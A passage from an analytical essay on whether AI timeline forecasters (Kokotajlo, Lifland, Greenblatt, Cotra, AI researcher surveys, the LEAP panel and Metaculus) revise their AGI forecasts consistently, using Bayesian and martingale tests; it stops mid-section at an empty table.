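Both men also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier in April, which would put them at roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", says coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. Time horizons had been growing quickly, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

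That second change resembles the mistake Carlsmith described, where someone expects a better system and then becomes more worried when it arrives. The change would be a mistake only if Kokotajlo had expected a model that good by then, and the update suggests he hadn't.

In August the group added two other ways to predict when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the gain over unaided speed would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times unaided speed. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date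 of May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, as adjusted by the group, implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. With three and a half months, the same calculation gives November 2027. His judgment about this one input therefore shifted the date by six months, nearly as much as his whole revision between April and August.

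The full model's three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project says its members may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm" their existing views when choosing the inputs. The project also began to state that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its members had previously disagreed about whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so some of the movement between April and August may come from a change in what they were forecasting.

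The group also grades the scenario it published in 2025, which leaves less room for this kind of judgment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) divided actual progress by predicted progress on each measure. The scenario predicted that AI systems would score 85% on a benchmark of software problems by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

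### METR's estimate and the November revision

From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

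Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

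Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised the group's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. (This agrees with the earlier figures, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72.) In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

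The November forecasts focus on the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone between the automated coder and AGI. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the update's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

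In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR but did not work on its report, explains why a doubling in the pace of progress might be large enough to justify this. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if better methods alone have doubled its pace, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so their labor is only part of what produces better methods. If labor and computing power matter about equally, speeding up discovery two to three times requires speeding up labor by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, and Cotra's final guess is that labor has sped up about ten times.

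Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup from AI of about twelve times. One of the figures Kokotajlo had considered in August was a private estimate that AI was speeding up research labor by only 1.7 times. If Cotra is right, that estimate was far too low.

A consistent forecaster can make a revision this large. Suppose that in August she gives a 30% chance to a superhuman AI researcher before 2028 and a 4% chance to learning by November that AI has sped up progress this much, which would take her to 70%. If she learns otherwise, she should end up at

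(30% − 0.04 × 70%) / 0.96 = 28.3%.

Her forecast had a 96% chance of falling by less than two points and a 4% chance of rising by 40. The expected fall and rise cancel out, so she had no reason to revise it in August.

The harder question is how far METR's estimate should move someone who considered such an acceleration so unlikely. Say that an assessment like METR's would report a figure this high 80% of the time if the acceleration were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, a forecaster should then think it only 25% likely to be real:

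0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

If such a false report would occur only 1% of the time, the answer is 77%. Lifland and colleagues instead kept the runs of their model that matched METR's figures and discarded the rest, which more or less treats the estimate as correct. In the runs they kept, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

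They had some justification, because when a model gives a probability under 4% to something that appears to have happened, there is reason to doubt the model as well as the report. They spent part of the update looking for what had gone wrong with their model. But with 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same 80% share would mean that AI was speeding up progress by only about 1.3 times.

Critics disagree about whether the forecasters who revised their forecasts in November updated too late or too quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of them were correcting earlier failures to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing fast internal progress, and he asks, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are updating too quickly. He points out that METR's report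 is about automating AI research, and that people with long timelines often accept this could happen soon. They doubt that an AI that excels at AI research would quickly excel at everything else, because it may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration.

The August model predicted something much lower, which answers Mowshowitz's question for at least one group. The November revision therefore looks more like the result of a miscalibrated model than of a forecaster ignoring her own expectations. Tadepalli's first objection is strong against the new TED-AI forecast but much weaker against the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, which is the one METR's evidence bears on directly.

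Forecasters can avoid some of these disputes by stating in advance what news would change their minds. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Mythos was a new Anthropic model, and the company's staff had reported an average fourfold speed-up in a survey. The post describes the evidence for that figure as extremely limited. A forecaster who has written this and later accepts the figure can revise sharply without anyone having to guess what they previously believed.

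### What the tests can establish

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI has changed eleven times since 2018, including the three revisions of 2026. It moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times, so it reversed direction only twice. If each change had been equally likely to continue or reverse the previous one, two or fewer reversals would happen about 5% of the time. Lifland's revisions follow almost the same pattern.

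How strongly this suggests slow updating depends on how one counts the revisions. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later three times between August 2025 and January 2026, by about two and a half years in total, and all three moves may reflect one change of mind. Treating them as a single revision raises the 5% to more than 14%. The calculation also assumes that each revision is equally likely to continue or reverse the direction of the last, but median forecasts can be consistent without meeting that condition. Lifland's record isn't a second independent case, because the two men work together and react to the same news.

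Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved back about three and a half years during 2025, from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later. Under a constant hazard rate, a year without AGI would have moved it by only one year, so the rest must have come from news, new arguments or error. In November 2025 he wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

A fixed-year probability gives a fairer test. Kokotajlo gave 30% to arrival by 2040 in 2018. His present figure is probably around 90%, since in August 2026 he gave a 90% chance to an automated coder by April 2030, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By the limit on how far a credence may climb, a consistent forecaster who starts at 30% can reach 90% with a probability of up to

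30% / 90% = one in three.

The test therefore doesn't detect a fault in the longest and most dramatic of these records, even though its median moved by about 40 years.

A nearer deadline might have been more revealing. If Kokotajlo had given only a 5% probability to arrival by 2030 in 2018, his later rise to about 50% would have had at most a one-in-ten chance. The group's published history doesn't include his 2018 probability for 2030. It could have been as high as 25%, and the rise would then have had at most a one-in-two chance.

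Kokotajlo's two reversals can be checked in a similar way. His credence in AGI by the end of 2027 was about 50% in January 2025 and lower a year later. In November 2026 it may have been back near 50%, the middle of the range that the group's forecasters gave. If it had fallen to 20% in between, a consistent forecaster would have had at most a 25% chance of making the whole round trip. The chance of falling from 50% to 20% is at most 62.5%, and the chance of then returning to 50% is at most 40%. One such trip is unremarkable, but a third or fourth would start to look like overreaction.

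This evidence doesn't show whether Kokotajlo and Lifland updated well. They could have responded promptly to a series of real surprises, or they could have revised too slowly for years. The tests can't tell these apart with a single milestone and early entries that are partly guesswork. The records do rule out the claim that the two men only ever postpone AGI, or only ever bring it forward.

### Ryan Greenblatt

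Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, moved his timelines later in August 2025 even though AI had been progressing faster than usual. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But he had taken seriously some arguments that progress in 2025 would be much faster than that, with systems succeeding at eight-hour tasks 50% of the time by August. This hadn't happened, so he considered timelines of less than three years less likely than before.

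The reasoning is a good example of consistent updating, because the direction of a revision depends on how progress compares with what the forecaster expected, not with some outside standard. In the copy of the post that Redwood Research published, Greenblatt also roughly calculated that with a doubling time of 170 days, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, though he wasn't very confident about extrapolating that far.

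Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt's view and moved his median to the end of 2029. In the spring, a reader had asked him about METR's new time-horizon data, and he had replied that he would wait for the summer and that his timelines would shorten if the trend was accelerating. Greenblatt's doubling times suggest that it was, at least a little, yet Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened. He didn't break a clear commitment, because he hadn't said how much acceleration he would need to see, but a number would have made his statement much easier to check.

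In 2026 Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The milestone and deadline stayed the same, so the two figures are directly comparable, which is rarely true of the medians. A consistent forecaster who starts at 15% has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 30%. The two changes also went in opposite directions, so his published record shows no steady drift.

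### Ajeya Cotra

Cotra published one of the best-known AI forecasts in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based the range of her estimates on biological comparisons, such as the amount of computation in a human brain. She revised her forecast two years later.

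| Figure | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Probability by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median date | 2050 | About 2040 |

When her median moved by ten years, her probability for 2036 rose by 20 points and her probability for 2050 rose by only ten. A consistent forecaster could have up to a 43% chance of making the first rise and up to an 83% chance of making the second.

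A reader found a problem within Cotra's 2022 figures, which put the probability of transformative AI at 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. If 2040 passed without transformative AI, her probability that it would arrive in the next ten years should be 10% out of the remaining 50%, or 20%. The reader expected to hold a much higher probability in that situation. If Cotra would have too, her 2022 figures conflicted with the view she would expect to hold later, and she could have discovered this in 2022 by asking herself what she would believe if 2040 passed without transformative AI. She had warned that her numbers were rough and volatile, so the conflict may come from rounding.

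Another reader compared the 2020 model's probabilities, about 5% by 2028 and 10% by 2032, with a later update by Cotra and found that they had risen about fivefold. A consistent forecaster has at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising a probability that much. But the 2020 figures were for the date when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, and the later ones were for a weaker kind of system, so part of the increase wasn't a change of mind.

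Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the 2020 report got most of its premises right, including that larger models would keep improving, but that its forecast of AGI around the 2050s no longer seems plausible. A forecaster can apparently understand the main cause of progress and still get the date wrong by decades.

Cotra also makes forecasts that can be checked within a year, and these provide better evidence about her habits. In January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon any AI system would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best system at the time had a time horizon of about five hours at 50% reliability. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this to a median of 24 in case progress had sped up, with an 80% chance that the figure would be above about 15. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours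 for Claude Opus 4.6, although with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

She has noticed this error more than once, so she can allow for it in her next forecast. Many others made the same error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that he, AI experts, the public and forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main exception, and were slightly too optimistic.

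These errors aren't independent, since they all concern the same 18 months. They are still a reason for Cotra to set her next median further above the trend than the few hours she added in January, unless she thinks whatever caused the underestimates has stopped.

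## What do repeated surveys and crowd forecasts of AGI show?

Surveys and forecasting sites usually publish a consensus forecast, the mean or median of answers from hundreds or thousands of people to the same question. This consensus can drift in a predictable direction even when every person in it is consistent, which limits how well it can substitute for the short records that individual forecasters leave.

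### How consistent people produce a predictable average

Suppose everyone starts with the same expected date for AGI, and let x be the number of decades by which AGI will arrive before that date. Everyone's initial beliefs about x follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the standard deviation is ten years. Each year, every person receives a private signal equal to x plus a random error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors are independent.

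By Bayes' rule, a person who has received n signals estimates x as their sum divided by n + 1. After a first signal s₁, her estimate is s₁/2. She expects the second signal to equal that estimate on average, so she expects her next estimate to be

(s₁ + s₁/2)/3 = s₁/2.

She therefore expects no change, as the martingale property requires. But across a large number of such people, the random errors cancel out, so the average signal is x and the average estimate after n signals is nx/(n + 1). The right-hand columns of the table show what happens if AGI actually comes 12 years early.

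| Signals per person | Average estimate | If x is 12 years | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 years | |
| 1 | x/2 | 6 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 2x/3 | 8 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 3x/4 | 9 years | 1 year |
| 4 | 4x/5 | 9.6 years | 0.6 years |

Every revision moves the average date earlier. An onlooker who sees it move six years earlier can be sure that it will move earlier again, and can even calculate that the total shift will approach twelve years. Each revision is between a third and three-fifths of the one before, so the consensus would look badly inefficient in Nordhaus's regression, even though none of its members has made a mistake.

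Credences behave the same way. Suppose everyone gives a 50% chance to AGI by some year, and then each person gets private hints that are right two times in three. If AGI will arrive by that year, the average credence rises to 55.6% after one hint and 60% after two. If it won't, the average falls to 44.4% and then 40%.

The members can't exploit the pattern because each one knows only her own signals. If they all saw the average after the first round, they could double it and reach the right answer immediately. The pattern also disappears if everyone receives the same signal, because the consensus then moves exactly as each member's forecast does. Much of the news about AI is public, which weakens the averaging explanation. But a new model's test scores have no agreed meaning, and the example still applies if each forecaster's interpretation contains an independent error.

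### What economists found when they compared the two levels

In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) proposed a test of how slowly a consensus absorbs news. It fits the line

actual value − consensus forecast = a + b · (latest revision of the consensus) + error.

A positive b means the consensus tends to move too little, so that the outcome lies further in the same direction, while a negative b means it tends to move too far. In the example above, b is 2 after the second signal because the consensus has just moved two years and is still four years short of the outcome.

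Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that b was 1.2 for forecasts of US inflation about a year ahead. If a consensus closes a fixed share g of the remaining gap each quarter, b equals (1 − g)/g, so a b of 1.2 means the consensus closes about 45% of the remaining gap each quarter.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression on consensus forecasts and on the individual forecasts that make them up. Their data were 22 forecast series from two American surveys of professional forecasters, covering variables such as economic growth, unemployment and interest rates. In the 22 series, b was positive for the consensus in 17 and negative for individuals in 14. For industrial production, b was 0.71 for the consensus and −0.16 for individuals.

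The consensus can underreact even when every forecaster overreacts to her own signal, because she doesn't react at all to anyone else's. In the earlier example, suppose everyone reacts 50% too strongly to the first signal, which is about the size of the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues estimated. Each person then moves to 0.75 × s₁ instead of 0.5 × s₁. This is too far given what she knows, so her b is −1/3. The consensus moves to 0.75x, which still falls short of x, so its b is +1/3.

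The finding about individuals has exceptions, since forecasters underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates. Using some of the same survey data, the economist Jeff Fuhrer concluded that individuals significantly underreact in general. In *Information Rigidities* (2014), Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues studied about 189,000 individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries and also found that individuals adjusted their forecasts too slowly.

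But averaging made the sluggishness much worse. When Dovern and colleagues predicted each revision from the previous one, the slope was about 0.40 for average forecasts and 0.20 for individual ones. The slope was higher for the average in 29 of the 31 countries where they could compare the two. Out-of-date answers don't explain much of this, because 80–90% of the forecasters revised their figures at least once every three months.

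The test of Dovern and colleagues suits AI better than Coibion and Gorodnichenko's because it doesn't require anyone to know the outcome. But a positive slope in a consensus forecast of AGI would be weak evidence that any particular person had updated badly. Judging that requires each person's answers over time.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 using very similar questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the last two surveys. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, all of whom had recently published at one of two leading conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778, from six publication venues.

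One group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do this for every occupation.

| Survey | Median date, every task | Median date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

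The median for every task fell by 13 years between the last two surveys, which were AI Impacts says only fourteen months apart.

ChatGPT came out between the surveys. Grace and colleagues tested the fall among the respondents they had asked for dates instead of probabilities, and found that a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times if opinion had not changed.

The fall in the median date looks smaller as a change in probability. The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, though the actual figure was probably a little higher because such curves tend to flatten as they rise. The 2023 forecast gave 50% by 2047. A single consistent forecaster who started at 33% would have up to a two-in-three chance of ever reaching 50%.

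The change between 2016 and 2022 was larger than it looks, because the passage of time alone should have made the date later. In 2016 the median was 2061, 45 years away. With a constant hazard rate and no news, six years without an arrival would have moved it to 2067. It moved to 2060 instead, so the researchers surveyed in 2022 were about seven years more optimistic about the pace of progress than that calculation implies. But the date for automating all occupations moved 28 years later over the same period, which makes it hard to believe that either date reflects a settled opinion.

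These comparisons also reflect changes in who answers, as well as changes of mind. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published recently, so each survey reaches mostly different people. Suppose 40% of respondents to one survey say 2040 and 60% say 2080, for an average of 2064. If the next survey happens to reach a group in which 60% say 2040 and 40% say 2080, the average falls to 2056 even if nobody has changed their mind.

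Grace and colleagues looked for this problem and found little sign of it. Respondents from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two, and most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The mix of respondents could still matter, since those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to master every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. But a 13-year shift would require a big change in the mix, so most of the shift probably reflects a real change of opinion in the field.

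The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment. A fair comparison over time has to use the same method for every survey.

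The surveys give little evidence on whether the researchers could have foreseen the 13-year fall, because they provide only one pair of successive revisions, and the first, a fall of one year, gave no warning of the second. Forecasts of narrower tasks are more informative because some of the outcomes are known. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by around 2027. Those surveyed in 2023 said 2025, though AI could arguably already do it when they were surveyed.

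Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Compared with 2016, forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 original tasks. Some of this later movement is consistent, since a forecaster should push back her date when a task she expected hasn't been achieved. It also shows that researchers weren't simply moving every date earlier each year.

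AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. An early arrival doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since half of all events should arrive before a well-calibrated median, but this apparent solution came less than two years into an expected wait of about thirty.

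### A panel that answers the same question twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids the problem of changing samples by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the three-year project, which it describes in *Introducing LEAP*. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments).

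In the summer of 2025, the panelists estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

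| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This question is close to ideal for testing consistency. The year is fixed, the same people answered twice, and the expected level is the average of a fixed quantity, so the martingale property applies. The scale is also bounded, which rules out the rare, enormous surprises that can make a steady drift in expected dates compatible with consistent forecasting.

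The averages rose, but 74% of the 264 people stayed within one level of their first answer. Another 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, which is about 40 large rises and 29 large falls. If each of those 69 people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen more than a fifth of the time. So the large revisions weren't clearly in one direction, even though everyone had lived through the same nine months of AI news.

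In 2025 the superforecasters' average was 0.36 levels below the experts', and by 2026 the gap had shrunk to 0.17. If superforecasters know they tend to move towards the experts, they should move the rest of the way now. But one such movement isn't enough to establish a tendency. The superforecasters may have been more surprised by the year's progress because they had expected less of it.

A third round of the same question would allow a better test. The institute could check whether people who raised their answers by more than the panel's average between the first and second rounds did so again between the second and third. This comparison would cancel out news that moved everyone's answers equally, which is the main reason a thousand forecasts of one milestone can carry only as much information as two or three independent ones. Random errors in people's answers would still distort the result.

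The 2026 survey also included a question about AGI, defined as AI that most of the panel agrees can outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives rough overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. These overall probabilities would be the figures to compare with the panel's next answers, since the conditional date could move just because people changed their minds about whether AGI will arrive this century.

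The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked the panel about other subjects, including catastrophes (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and longer lifespans (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus has run a question on when general AI will arrive since 2020, and its users can change their forecasts at any time. To count as general, an AI system must pass four tests, one of which involves robotics. Records of the crowd's median forecast exist for several dates.

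| Date of reading | Median date for general AI | 25% and 75% dates |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | |
| Around early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 and April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 and June 2045 |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 | |

The first reading comes from Hadshar, and the March 2026 reading comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus question page. The others come from an early version of that page, a later Metaculus listing and the current page, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

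According to 80,000 Hours, the crowd's median forecast put AGI 50 years away as recently as 2020. The median fell by another ten years between late 2022 and early 2025, rose by about three years during 2025, and fell by about the same amount in 2026. The crowd followed much the same path as Kokotajlo, who also lengthened his timeline in 2025 and shortened it in 2026.

The first and last readings of April 2030 make it look as though the crowd learned nothing in almost two years, but it must have received some encouraging news. In early 2025 it gave a 25% chance to general AI arriving by October 2026. That month passed without an arrival. By the formula for selection in an earlier section, its 50% probability for April 2030 should then have fallen to

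(50% − 25%)/(1 − 25%) = 33%.

It was back at 50% in December 2026, so other evidence must have made up the difference of 17 points.

The swing in between is smaller when measured in probability. In October 2025 the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2033, which suggests about 33% for April 2030. Its probability for that date went from 50% to 33% and back to 50%. A single consistent forecaster would have at most a 75% chance of such a fall and at most a 67% chance of then recovering, so the chance of both could be as high as 50%.

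Metaculus also has a question about a weaker form of general AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its median was 2028 in October 2022. It showed 11 December 2026 in what seems to be late 2024, and 2 May 2027 in a later reading, probably from mid-2025. The forecast date slipped by about five months over roughly half a year, as one would expect if nothing had happened except the passage of time.

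These readings come from a changing group of people. The number of forecasters on the general AI question grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 between early 2025 and December 2026, and the newcomers may have had different views from earlier forecasters. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the question attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. If more of them joined after an exciting product launch, the median could fall without anyone revising a forecast.

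Private information is a weaker explanation for drift on Metaculus than in a survey, because the site shows everyone the crowd's estimate. Users can combine that estimate with their own evidence, but they can also copy it, or copy the same well-known forecasters. The question page lists the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update among the key factors that users have suggested. If Metaculus and that group agree, they therefore shouldn't be counted as two independent opinions.

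### Have the errors run in one direction?

If a consensus forecast always errs in the same direction, the forecasters haven't fully used the evidence in their own record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to Hadshar, although only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered that question. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 3%.

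Those long-range forecasts remain open, but several of the tournament's short-range ones have resolved. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes this and reports a similar error by the LEAP panel. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

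A reader noted that this score meant five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15. The jump was therefore less impressive than it seemed. AI still took only weeks to reach a level that the experts had expected in five years.

The panel made a smaller error of the same kind in spring 2026. When the survey began on 20 April, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

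The panelists could have anticipated part of this. Their median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, implied a doubling about every 216 days. That is almost the same as the long-run doubling time of 210 days that Greenblatt calculated in 2025, but he also found that time horizons were by then doubling every 135 days. At that faster rate, the forecast would have been about 5.6 hours, close to the six hours that Todd, one of the panelists, predicted. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt's figures are for 50% reliability, and some forecasters may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But the median forecast apparently reflected almost none of the recent acceleration.

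A group with more interest in AI did better. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's survey forecasts of what would happen in 2025. The survey's organizers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
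| Software problems in Python | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was just over half the actual figure, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even tripling the correct figure, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, would have given only $19.2 billion.

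The same people also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. If the three were independent, the forecasts implied about a 12% chance of this, so it is only mild evidence that the estimates were too low. But the forecasters overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

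The errors therefore ran mostly in one direction for AI's abilities and revenue, but not for its effects on society. Todd says that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. In 2022, 2025 and 2026, broad panels of experts and superforecasters underestimated technical progress more than the enthusiasts did. By the third time, they could take the earlier errors into account. Although the errors within each period aren't independent, members of these panels had good reason to raise their next benchmark forecasts before seeing any new results.

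It is less clear whether they should also have brought forward their dates for AGI. In the survey Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but their forecasts for 2025 were no more accurate overall than those of people with later dates. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still put AGI decades away if she thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult. A surprising score should then change her date only a little. But she would be inconsistent if she had treated slow progress on the same benchmarks as strong evidence for a late date.

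## Why might a published date be revised for reasons other than evidence?

The martingale property applies to a forecaster's beliefs, but readers see only the dates she publishes. If the two differ, her published dates can drift even though her beliefs are consistent. She can also misreport her beliefs every time and still publish dates that pass every consistency test.

### Belief and report

Let B be the expected date a forecaster believes in, and let b be the number of years she takes off before publishing it. She then publishes B − b. If B′ and b′ are the values next time, her published revision is

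(B′ − B) − (b′ − b).

If her beliefs are consistent, the first bracket averages zero. A constant bias makes the second bracket zero as well, so someone who always announces a date two years earlier than she believes will pass any test based on average revisions. Only comparing her dates with the outcome could reveal the bias, and a single outcome is weak evidence because honest forecasts often miss by two years.

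A forecaster who publishes dates earlier than the ones she believes can't keep subtracting the same amount. If she always takes off two years, then once she believes the milestone is two years away, she would have to announce that it arrives today. She must therefore subtract less as the milestone gets closer, which moves her published date later even if her own estimate hasn't changed.

Suppose a speaker believes throughout that the milestone will arrive in 2030, but always announces the halfway point between now and then.

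| Year of announcement | Believed date | Announced date | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
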